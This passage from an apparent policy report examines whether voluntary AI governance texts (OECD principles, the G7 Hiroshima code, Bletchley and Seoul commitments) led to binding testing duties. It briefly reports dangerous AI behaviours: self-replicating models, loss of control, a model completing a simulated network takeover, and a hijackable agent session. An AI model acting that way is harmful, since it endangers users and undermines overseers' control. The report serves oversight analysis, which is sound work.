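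Floridi thinks the closest precedent may be the control of nuclear technology as a whole. The first nuclear explosions were in 1945, and the IAEA followed in 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. He attributes this progress to a series of proliferation crises. He sees AI as different because it changes over months or years, which gives institutions less time to catch up, and because the powerful actors best placed to unify its governance have the least incentive to do so. The second difference is less clear-cut than he suggests, since the nuclear powers also had strong reasons to protect their freedom of action.

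Chernobyl also suggests that an AI accident might lead to a duty to report serious incidents. Governments could probably agree on this sooner than on a duty to test every model before release, because developers would have to do little until something went wrong. Detection would be harder than it was in 1986, when fallout set off alarms in Sweden, because a model's dangerous capabilities leave no trace abroad until someone uses them.

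The chemicals case is more encouraging for testing, because AI developers already have voluntary practices that a law could adopt. But the London Guidelines gave every country the same procedure, whereas each AI company writes its own safety framework. In the forest case, Malaysia and India could prevent a meaningful treaty because the forests were on their territory, and the United States and China are in a similar position on frontier models. A large market such as the EU can still set conditions for models sold there, as it can for forest products.

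### How often soft law hardens

Four of the five fields in the table got a binding rule, but that does not mean 80 percent of vague declarations lead to one. These cases are well known largely because most of them led to binding rules, and scholars have much less reason to study forgotten declarations. The Forest Principles are unusual in being a famous failure.

Nobody appears to have established how often vague declarations become binding. Erdélyi and Goldsmith say only that soft law sometimes leads to harder law and in many cases has its own justification. Their examples of successful informal bodies include the Basel Committee, whose banking standards have no legal force until countries write them into their own rules. Nadarajah notes that the literature has not even provided data to support its claim that soft law is increasing. Across some 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000,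 countries were less willing to ratify those with specific obligations, but that finding is about who joins a treaty, not whether a vague text later leads to harder law.

Calculating how often non-binding texts become binding would require a full list of them, including the forgotten ones. Such lists are hard to compile, even for a single country. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Hathaway, 2022) points out that in the United States, non-binding agreements have not traditionally had to meet the domestic legal requirements for binding ones, although they have become more common and some are highly consequential.

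Case studies are also biased toward texts connected to binding law. Most of the texts in a soft-law project presented by the legal scholar Dinah Shelton had such a connection, for example because they filled gaps in a treaty, the Carnegie Endowment (2000) reported. A text attached to a treaty already has parties, meetings and often a secretariat, so it is probably more likely to become binding than a declaration from a one-off summit.

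A binding rule may follow soft law because the soft law failed. According to Floridi, technology companies adopted codes of conduct and set up advisory councils and ethics boards between 2004 and 2019, but none of these really changed how top executives behaved. He advised or belonged to all the initiatives he names. The EU then regulated the industry through the GDPR and later laws on digital markets, online services and AI. In a simple count, those codes would look like soft law that became binding, although legislators acted because the codes had not worked.

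## What came of the OECD principles and the G7 code of conduct?

The OECD adopted its five AI principles in May 2019, so legislators have had longer to use them than any later AI declaration. Under the principles, AI should serve inclusive growth, sustainable development and people's well-being. The organisations that build and run AI systems should respect human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, be open about how the systems work, and be accountable for them. The systems should be robust, secure and safe.

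Of the five OECD principles, the safety principle comes closest to a commitment to test AI systems. Under its current wording, AI systems should work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, without posing "unreasonable safety and/or security risks". When the OECD updated the principles in May 2024, it added that there should be ways to override, repair or safely decommission a system that threatens to cause undue harm. Neither version specifies a test, when to run it, or who decides which risks are unreasonable.

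### How the OECD definition entered law

The OECD text's definition of an AI system has been easier to turn into law. The 2019 version covered systems that work towards "human-defined objectives". In November 2023 the OECD revised the definition to allow for objectives that nobody had stated, and added "content" to the list of outputs to cover generative AI.

| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | Council of Europe convention, 2024 | California's frontier AI law, 2025 |
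|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | Same | Same | Same | "engineered or machine-based system" |
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| How it works | Not specified | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023, with "infer" for "infers" |
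| Examples of outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus content | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 | None |
| Effect | Influences "real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | As OECD 2023 | "may" for "can" | As OECD 2023 |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems vary in autonomy and in "adaptiveness after deployment" | Autonomy as in OECD 2019, adaptiveness as in OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 | Varies in autonomy; adaptiveness left out |

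The Council of Europe certainly drew on the OECD, because the convention's explanatory report credits the OECD's definition of November 2023. The only evidence that California did the same is its wording, but the shared phrases are too long and unusual to be a coincidence.

In the EU's case, it is less clear who borrowed from whom. The European Commission's 2021 proposal already contained the OECD's 2019 phrase about human-defined objectives. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version with "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments", five months before the OECD adopted those phrases. Experts were revising both texts at the same time, so the OECD may have borrowed some wording from the EU. But the full clause about inferring outputs from inputs was in neither the Commission's proposal nor the Parliament's version, and negotiators agreed on the Act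 a month after the OECD published that clause. The Act's preamble refers to alignment with international organisations but does not name the OECD.

Japan is an exception. It endorsed the OECD principles in 2019, but its 2025 AI law defines AI as technology that can replace human cognition, inference and judgement.

None of these laws took a duty to test frontier models from the OECD's safety principle. The OECD's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include a spam filter, so a legislature that wants to single out frontier models has to add its own criterion. California added a threshold of 10^26 training operations, which has no counterpart in the OECD text. Texas adopted nearly the whole definition in 2025, but its law mostly prohibits particular harmful uses and does not require anyone to test frontier models. The Council of Europe convention mentions testing before first use,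 but only "where appropriate".

This difference is not very surprising, because a common definition saves companies from having to work out in each country whether their product counts as AI, and it costs them little, since the law sets out their duties elsewhere. A rule on unreasonable risk costs somebody money, and its drafters have to decide what is unreasonable. The safety principle did carry over into one passage on testing, in the G7 code of conduct, which contains the phrase "do not pose unreasonable risks". The code builds explicitly on the OECD principles, but it is also voluntary.

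### The Hiroshima code

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit in Japan, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. On 30 October they published a set of guiding principles for advanced AI and a longer code of conduct for the organisations that develop it. The code lists eleven actions:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, including before and during release.
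2. Find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Report publicly on what systems can do, their limits and their appropriate uses.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with other organisations.
5. Write, follow and disclose policies on governance and risk management.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Develop ways to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks.
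8. Give priority to research on reducing risks.
9. Give priority to AI that helps with global problems such as climate change and disease.
10. Help to develop and adopt international technical standards.
11. Manage the quality of data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Most of the G7 code's provisions on testing are in its first action, which says developers should use "diverse internal and independent external testing measures", such as red-teaming, at several points and particularly before release. Under the second action, they should look for "vulnerabilities, and, where appropriate, incidents and patterns of misuse" after release. The code also lists dangers that testers should consider "as appropriate", including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves.

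The code is more precise than the OECD principles but still quite loose. It does not specify how much testing is enough, how independent outside testers must be or what result should stop a release. Nor does it define the systems it covers, beyond calling them the most advanced. *Shaping Global AI Governance* (2024), by Habuka and Socol de la Osa for the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that the drafters left the term open so that the code could keep up with the technology.

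The G7 described the code as something for organisations to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The drafters were hoping for what Floridi calls iterative soft law, a step towards binding rules. They also promised to develop ways to monitor whether organisations followed the code.

### How the reporting framework works

Monitoring of the G7 code took 16 months to begin. G7 ministers agreed in Trento in March 2024 to develop it, and they asked the OECD to find ways to monitor "the voluntary application and implementation" of the code, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). That summer, the OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process* reports that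 participants liked the code's coverage but wanted clearer instructions, and that some worried about what would happen to confidential answers. The final questionnaire opened in February 2025.

Any organisation that develops, supplies or uses advanced AI can take part if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments that now works through the OECD), or that has signed up to the OECD principles. China meets none of these conditions, so developers based there cannot report.

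*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the first version of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) framework, which had 39 questions in seven sections. The first section covered how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks, including by testing. The others covered security, public documentation, governance and incidents, labelling of AI content, safety research, and benefits to society. There was no page limit, and an organisation could choose whether to write about one model or the whole company.

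The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to answer every question, attest that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. Before the OECD publishes the report in full, its staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that no question is blank, and that the links work. They do not assess whether the answers are true or the practices are good. The OECD lists the organisation on its website under a Hiroshima Process brand, with a warning that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

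The only sanction is removal from the list, which the OECD may impose if an organisation stops reporting, ignores a request for more information, gives false information or acts inconsistently with its report. The G7 gave the OECD the job of collecting and publishing answers, but not the power to judge them. The OECD does not check the substance of the answers, so someone else would have to discover any false information or inconsistent conduct.

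The attestation may matter more under deception law, because the company has confirmed in public that its account of its testing is accurate.

### Who reports, and what changed in version 2.0

According to *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the first 19 responses went online in April 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the early participants. Bogen and colleagues counted 24 responses by late November, nine from Japan and seven from the United States. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped design the questionnaire had reported.

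The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire in May 2026. It has tick-box questions alongside the open ones, so readers can count how many organisations report a given practice. It separates model developers from companies that build applications or simply use AI, covers AI agents, and is easier for small companies to complete. Bogen and colleagues had recommended several such changes that January, including a mix of structured and open questions. They had also asked for more information about whether outsiders had audited an organisation's answers, but the changes the OECD (2026) announced include no outside check.

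More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version at its release. They included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, as well as a preparatory school and the company that runs the Paris metro, but not Anthropic or Google. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* found that 31 organisations had reported by the end of September. At most about three in five of those that pledged had therefore done so by then. The rest may still report, because submissions stay open and the OECD will include any that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

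The increase from 19 to 31 participants is therefore weak evidence about frontier testing. A framework that aims for breadth will gain participants mainly among companies that train no frontier models, for which many questions about dangerous capabilities are irrelevant.

Other governments declare support for the Hiroshima Process by joining its Friends Group. Japan launched the group in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, and by August 2026 it had 69 countries and the EU. A separate partners' community includes companies and international bodies. Joining the Friends Group does not oblige a government to require anyone to test a model, which has probably helped the group grow.

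### What the reports contain about testing

The OECD's analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), covered 20 reports. Many organisations described red-teaming and using AI tools to help with evaluation. According to the OECD, developers of highly capable models also reported capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. It also found that large technology firms tended to have more advanced evaluation methods than small ones. The leading developers therefore reported doing much of what the code's first action describes.

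Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports and found that organisations described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates, benchmark results or other figures. Most did not clearly separate what they were doing from what they planned to do. Some frontier developers wrote at length about their policies but were vague about how these worked in practice, and others mostly linked to documents they had already published.

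The reports lack detail partly because many of the questions had the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer truthfully without describing what it does. Thirteen of the 24 organisations wrote about company-wide practice, ten mixed that with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about particular models. Readers often can't tell from a report whether outsiders tested a certain model before its release.

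Even perfect reports would not show whether the code had caused the testing, because several of the same companies had already promised it at the White House. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noticed that the reports also emphasised EU legislation as shaping the organisations' approaches. If so, some of what looks like compliance with a voluntary code is preparation for a binding law.

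The benefits that participants describe are mostly internal. Writing the report made them work out who was responsible for what, find gaps and gather scattered policies in one place. The OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework* sets out the audiences they had in mind, which included international bodies and policymakers. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants, and met objections when they proposed scoring or ranking the reports. Companies seem to value being seen to report more than being compared, although a ranking of such uneven documents would also have been rather unreliable.

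### Where governments used the code

The code appears in Japanese guidelines, the preamble of the EU AI Act and later G7 texts. Some of these are tied to it more closely than others, but none makes its eleven actions legally compulsory.

| Later text | Evidence of a link to the code | Strength | Legal effect on testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, 2024 | Names the Hiroshima principles and code | Very strong | None; the guidelines are voluntary |
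| Japan's AI law, 2025 | Refers to international norms without naming the code | Moderate | None; no duty to test |
| EU AI Act, preamble, 2024 | Repeats distinctive phrases and mentions "international approaches" | Strong | Helps to interpret a duty that has other origins |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Covers many of the same subjects | Weak | Helps companies comply with the Act |
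| G7 ministers' declaration, May 2026 | Names the Hiroshima Process | Very strong | None |
| G7 chair's statement, October 2026 | Names the process and closely follows the first action | Very strong | None |

#### The EU AI Act

The preamble of the Act lists risks that the most capable general-purpose models might pose. It attributes part of the list to "international approaches", and that part follows the Hiroshima code closely, often word for word. Both texts mention models "making copies of themselves", and both lists end with the risk that one event could set off a "chain reaction with considerable negative effects" on "an entire city".

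The White House commitments are an earlier source for some of this, including self-replication. But the sentence about a chain reaction and a city appears in the Hiroshima code and not in the White House text, so the EU's drafters must have drawn on the code or a draft of it. The dates fit, since the negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models in the five or six weeks after the G7 published the code. Another passage of the preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing", which is also nearly the code's wording, though that phrase alone would be weak evidence.

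This is the clearest case of Hiroshima wording in a binding instrument, but the code is not why the EU has a testing duty. In June 2023, four months before the code, the European Parliament had already voted to make developers of foundation models identify and reduce risks through testing, and had suggested involving independent experts. The code supplied a description of what to look for, which appears in the Act's preamble. Judges and regulators use the preamble to interpret the Act's articles, but it imposes no duties itself.

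Habuka and Socol de la Osa expected the influence to come later, through the codes of practice that the Act requires, but the evidence for that is thinner. In June 2026 CeSIA, the French AI safety group, compared version 2.0 of the reporting framework with the Act and its code of practice. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, CeSIA found that 80 percent of the questions touched on EU requirements and that 58 percent of those aligned strongly or partly. That is about 46 percent of all the questions. The OECD wrote version 2.0 after both EU texts, so the overlap cannot show that the G7 influenced them. Some of it probably exists because the OECD tried to match EU law.

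#### Japan

In April 2024 Japan put the Hiroshima principles directly into its AI Guidelines for Business, where it also told developers of advanced systems to follow the code. Because the guidelines are voluntary, this added the international commitments to national soft law but did not make them binding.

In February 2024, members of Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed going further, with a law that would have required developers of powerful foundation models to take seven measures, including third-party vulnerability checks. Habuka and Socol de la Osa note that these measures matched the White House commitments, and they thought the Hiroshima code could help put them into practice.

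The law that parliament passed in May 2025 is quite different, and is mainly about promoting AI research and use. Companies must cooperate with government policy, and the government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give guidance and advice, but it cannot fine anyone under the law. The law does not require anyone to test a model before release. It does require the government to prepare non-binding guidelines in keeping with "international norms". The Hiroshima code, which is also non-binding, is an obvious candidate because Japan led the work on it, but the law does not name it.

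Japan did more than any other country to create the code, but did not make it binding. The code may even have made a stricter law seem less necessary, as in Floridi's substitutive soft law, where a voluntary text takes the place of enforcement. This is speculation, and Japan would probably have chosen a light law anyway, since it had preferred guidelines to general AI legislation for years before the code.

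#### The G7 in 2026

G7 digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026, the day after the OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework. Their declaration (G7, 2026) commends the revised framework and acknowledges that malicious actors might use AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The ministers promised to "initiate discussions" on making risk assessment frameworks easier to compare, but did not call on developers to carry out any tests.

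The G7's digital ministers returned to the subject at an online meeting on 20 October, and France, as chair, then issued a statement on frontier AI. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, summarised the statement from the Japanese government's translation. The statement covers the dangers in more detail than the May declaration and mentions unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control.

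The content of the G7's position on testing barely changed between 2023 and 2026, but the commitment weakened from calling for measures to discussing them. In 2023 the G7 called on developers to identify, evaluate and reduce risks through appropriate measures at every stage of development, both before and during "deployment and placement on the market". In October 2026 the ministers discussed appropriate measures that developers could take at every stage of development, including before and during deployment and placement on the market, to identify, assess and mitigate risks. The comparison calls for some caution because a chair's statement describes a meeting and is a different kind of text from a code of conduct.

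The ministers also considered creating a new body. In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had said that he was talking to his counterparts about an organisation to tackle AI safety, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). In the October statement, the ministers only list a dedicated high-level group as one option for better coordination. They favour using existing bodies, including the Hiroshima reporting framework, in voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts. It is unclear whether the option is connected to Solomon's proposal, since the only evidence is that the statement came a month after his remarks.

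### Does the code make national rules compatible?

Habuka and Socol de la Osa make the best case for the G7 code. G7 countries regulate AI in different ways, and most of the companies that develop advanced systems are based in one of them. Without common rules, those companies would have to repeat the same compliance work. A non-binding code can help because countries can use it without changing their legal systems, and it can still influence statutes, contracts and negligence cases.

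Some of the routes they identified have suffered setbacks since 2024. They hoped that Canada's AI bill would turn the code's principles into enforceable rules, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued. They also expected the US executive order on AI to produce guidance in line with the code, but President Trump revoked the order that month.

A text as general as the Hiroshima code is also compatible with nearly any national law, including one that requires no testing at all. Compatibility would be much more useful to a company if regulators in Brussels, Tokyo and Sacramento all accepted the result of a single evaluation. They would first have to agree on which models to test, how to test them and what counts as a pass. Habuka and Socol de la Osa concede that the code "lacks specificity" and is not yet useful as practical guidance. They proposed that the G7 add common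 definitions, a standard format for transparency reports, certification and repeated audits. Version 2.0 moves towards a standard format, but the OECD has explicitly ruled out treating a listing as certification.

Critics of reporting without verification can point to the same gaps. Bogen and colleagues think the framework is valuable overall, but they doubt that public reporting alone can ensure that companies manage risks thoroughly. They warn that people may come to see the reports as a public relations exercise if nobody knows how companies carry out the practices they describe. A careless developer could submit a well-written report that looks much like a careful developer's.

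The reports still have some value despite that objection. They give governments a list of practices that several large developers say they already follow, which a legislator could use to argue that a testing duty would not be unreasonable. The London Guidelines on chemicals helped in a similar way, but countries had used them for real shipments before negotiating a treaty. The Hiroshima framework has not had that kind of trial. Participants say it improved their internal processes, but nobody appears to have compared their testing before and after they joined, or with the testing of similar companies that did not join.

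## What came of the Bletchley promise that governments would test models?

In the Hiroshima code, the G7 asked developers to arrange their own testing, with outside help. Three days later, leaders at the Bletchley Park summit gave governments a role in testing too, but they did so outside the Bletchley Declaration.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* makes testing mainly the developers' responsibility. It affirms that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through "systems for safety testing". The governments' role, which the law firm Bird & Bird quotes in *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, is to develop evaluation metrics, testing tools and "relevant public sector capability". A government could do all of this without examining a commercial model.

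The testing promise comes from a shorter text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). It records a session on 2 November with leaders of ten countries, the EU and most of the leading Western developers. China signed the Declaration but did not join this session. The text is a chair's statement, in which the host reports what the participants "recognised" and "acknowledged", although Bird & Bird describe it as signed.

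| Question | Bletchley Declaration | Statement on safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Developers | Developers, while governments see that outside evaluations take place |
| Which models? | Frontier AI, especially "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" systems | The next generation of frontier models, with no threshold |
| How much access? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| When? | Safety matters throughout a system's life | Before and after deployment, with no minimum period |
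| What follows from a bad result? | Nothing specific | Developers are responsible for fixing problems; nobody has to delay a release |

The UK government fairly described the statement's intention as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging whether their models are safe. But the governments recognised only an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", so somebody else could do the testing, and no company promised to hand over a model.

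The governments' role was also limited to models "developed within their countries". Most frontier developers were American, so on a literal reading the United States would oversee most of the testing and share the results with other countries where it safely could. The statement leaves other governments free to protect their own citizens, but it doesn't entitle them to see a model. Britain's claim to early access rested more on Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's June 2023 announcement that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK early or priority access to their models for safety research.

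### From promise to access

Britain's AI Safety Institute, launched at the summit, grew out of a government taskforce that was already several months old. The United States announced its own institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the day before the testing session. Both governments were therefore building testing bodies before their leaders acknowledged a role in testing, so the statement cannot be why they started.

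Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. It later became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

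Access was patchy at first. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let the British institute test their newest models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had come close to doing so. Companies were reluctant to hand over valuable unreleased models and did not want to repeat the process for every government that set up an institute.

The first formal American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, came in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. They gave the US institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and published the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points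 out that the agreements did not cover every frontier developer and did not require anyone to tell the public about the testing.

In May 2026 the US institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from across the government can take part. American practice on access is now much more definite than anything in the Bletchley texts, but the public learns little from the testing because NIST did not name the evaluations or give their results.

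Developers have sometimes acted on bad test results without being forced to. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US institute had found two new weaknesses in its ChatGPT Agent product. Testers could combine them with a known attack to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. A company wants to fix a flaw like this anyway, and the repair takes little effort. It is harder to know what a developer would do if a test showed that the model itself was too dangerous to release.

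### The American order of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave more exact answers to some questions that Bletchley had left open. It directed agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

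Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still meet the terms. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, while the Bletchley participants had wanted tests for a range of risks to national security, public safety and society. By its own terms, the order's section on frontier models does not authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

An earlier draft of the order required a 90-day review before release, The Next Web reported, but Trump refused to sign it in May because he thought it could "dull America's edge". The law firm Skadden suggested in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that the voluntary framework might still become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. It also advised developers to consider allowing for the voluntary 30-day period in their release schedules, so the period may affect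 when companies release models even though nobody can enforce it.

Outsiders cannot check how the framework works in practice. The administration finalised it in August but had not published it more than a month after the order's deadline, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

American practice is somewhat less voluntary than the order suggests. The Congressional Research Service notes that by early July, before the framework existed, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Later that month, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that officials were dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that has seen this may not feel free to decline a test. But such pressure is a poor substitute for a legal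 duty, because no published rule sets out which results lead to a suspension or how a company can get one lifted.

### Seventeen days without access

In September 2026 it became clear how little Britain could do if access stopped. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on the 22nd, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites Politico's reporting that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the British institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

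A senior US official justified the request by saying "they're American companies". According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House also wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The request does not clearly contradict the 2023 statement, which gave each government a role in testing models developed in its own country and referred to sharing results, not models.

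The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days. By the time it ended, the three models had been on the market for almost three weeks, too late for a test before release. The British institute is a directorate of a government department and has no legal power to demand a model. Parliament would have to legislate to give it that power.

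### A government test in detail

In April 2026 the British institute published its test results for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced the model a few days earlier but limited it to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before others exploited them. One of the two kinds of hacking task the institute gave the model was "capture the flag", in which it had to exploit a weakness in a computer system to find hidden text. The model succeeded on 73 percent of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete a year earlier.

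The other task was a simulated attack on a company's network. It had 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimated that a human would need about 20 hours. The testers gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

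The simulated network had no human defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. Still, the test gave other governments and companies independent evidence about a model that most of them could not use.

The institute could not have used these results to require anything of Anthropic. Anthropic had decided to restrict the model before the institute published them, and could have chosen a general release instead.

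If a model's weights can be downloaded, governments can test it without asking anyone. The British AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese models of this kind, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. But unless the developer cooperates, governments can't start testing until the weights are public.

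### The international network

One later agreement can be traced to the Bletchley testing statement. In May 2024, leaders in Seoul agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) cites the testing statement by name. The ten countries and the EU that made the agreement are the same ones that took part in the Bletchley session. The resulting International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Kenya had joined by then, but Germany and Italy were not among the first members.

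The network has run three joint testing exercises, mainly to find out whether institutes in different countries can get comparable results:

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, led by the US, UK and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages | Small differences in method can change the results |
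| February 2025, led by Singapore | Two open-weight models in ten languages, with over 6,000 translated prompts on subjects such as crime and privacy | Safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and AI graders did not always agree with human ones |
| July 2025, led by Singapore and the UK | AI agents, on leaking sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | The institutes concentrated on problems of method and did not try to rank the models |

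The Mythos test shows why such details matter. A model that completes an attack in three attempts out of ten would probably fail if a tester let it try only once. Two institutes could therefore run the test correctly and reach opposite conclusions about whether the model can take over a network. To get comparable results, institutes have to agree on the number of attempts, the computing budget, the tools the model may use and how to grade its answers.

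Shared software helps with this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use Inspect, the British institute's free evaluation program, as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States. Two institutes that run the same Inspect test with the same settings are at least measuring the same thing. But the network has not agreed on what counts as a dangerous score, and no member has to accept another's result in place of its own test.

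In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes the joint exercises well, and a US administration that dislikes talk of AI safety can more easily support a group with that name. But the name no longer suggests that the members decide together whether a model is safe.

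### Does testing capacity count as hardening?

The Bletchley promise has not, strictly speaking, become a binding obligation, because neither institute's access agreements rest on a law that requires developers to submit their models. Of the three dimensions in *The Concept of Legalization*, precision has increased most, at least in the United States, while legal obligation has hardly changed. Delegation has increased a little, since someone other than the developer now examines the model, but the examiner cannot decide whether it may be released.

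The institutes still arguably matter to later law. If a statute had required government testing in 2023, there would have been almost nobody to carry it out. The British institute has since recruited specialists despite paying less than the private sector, and its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute proposes to use three years of testing experience to develop practices that could later inform formal standards, which regulators could then adopt. Some bills in the US Congress would give government evaluators legal powers, and these bills would be much less practical if no such evaluators existed.

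But expertise alone does not produce a law. The AI Security Institute says in the same document that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements", and Britain has not passed the frontier AI law its government once planned. A respected testing body may even make a law seem less necessary, as the Hiroshima code may have done in Japan.

The main argument against counting voluntary access as progress towards a duty is that the company decides whether its model is tested. Careless developers most need testing and have the most reason to refuse it. The Congressional Research Service similarly warns that under the 2026 order, major developers could decline to take part or the review could be too short to find the risks. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill to see its next model also has a reason to be tactful in what it publishes about that company. There is no public evidence that either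 institute has softened a finding for this reason, but outsiders would have difficulty detecting it.

This argument needs amending after September 2026, because the company's home government can make the choice instead. A British law could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, and a company would then have to weigh that market against a request from Washington. Without such a law, the institute had no leverage against the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that the institute rely less on early access and do more to support private testing firms and research on verification. That would make it less vulnerable to another interruption, but Britain would still need a developer's permission to examine a closed model before release.

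## Did companies keep the promises they made in Seoul?

Most of the large developers did the easiest part, which was to publish a safety framework. By December 2025, ten of the 16 companies that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments had published one, the only thing they had promised to do by a fixed date. The frameworks differ widely in what they require, and outsiders can seldom check whether a company follows its own. By July 2026, four leading developers had weakened or dropped their pledges to stop if a model became too dangerous.

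### What the companies signed

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024. The text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, names companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The UK government's page of the same title (2024) records that the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax and the American companies Magic and Nvidia had also joined by 7 February 2025.

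The companies promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Most of their other promises depend on words that each company could define for itself.

| Subject | What the companies promised | What each could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | To publish one "focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit | Which risks are severe |
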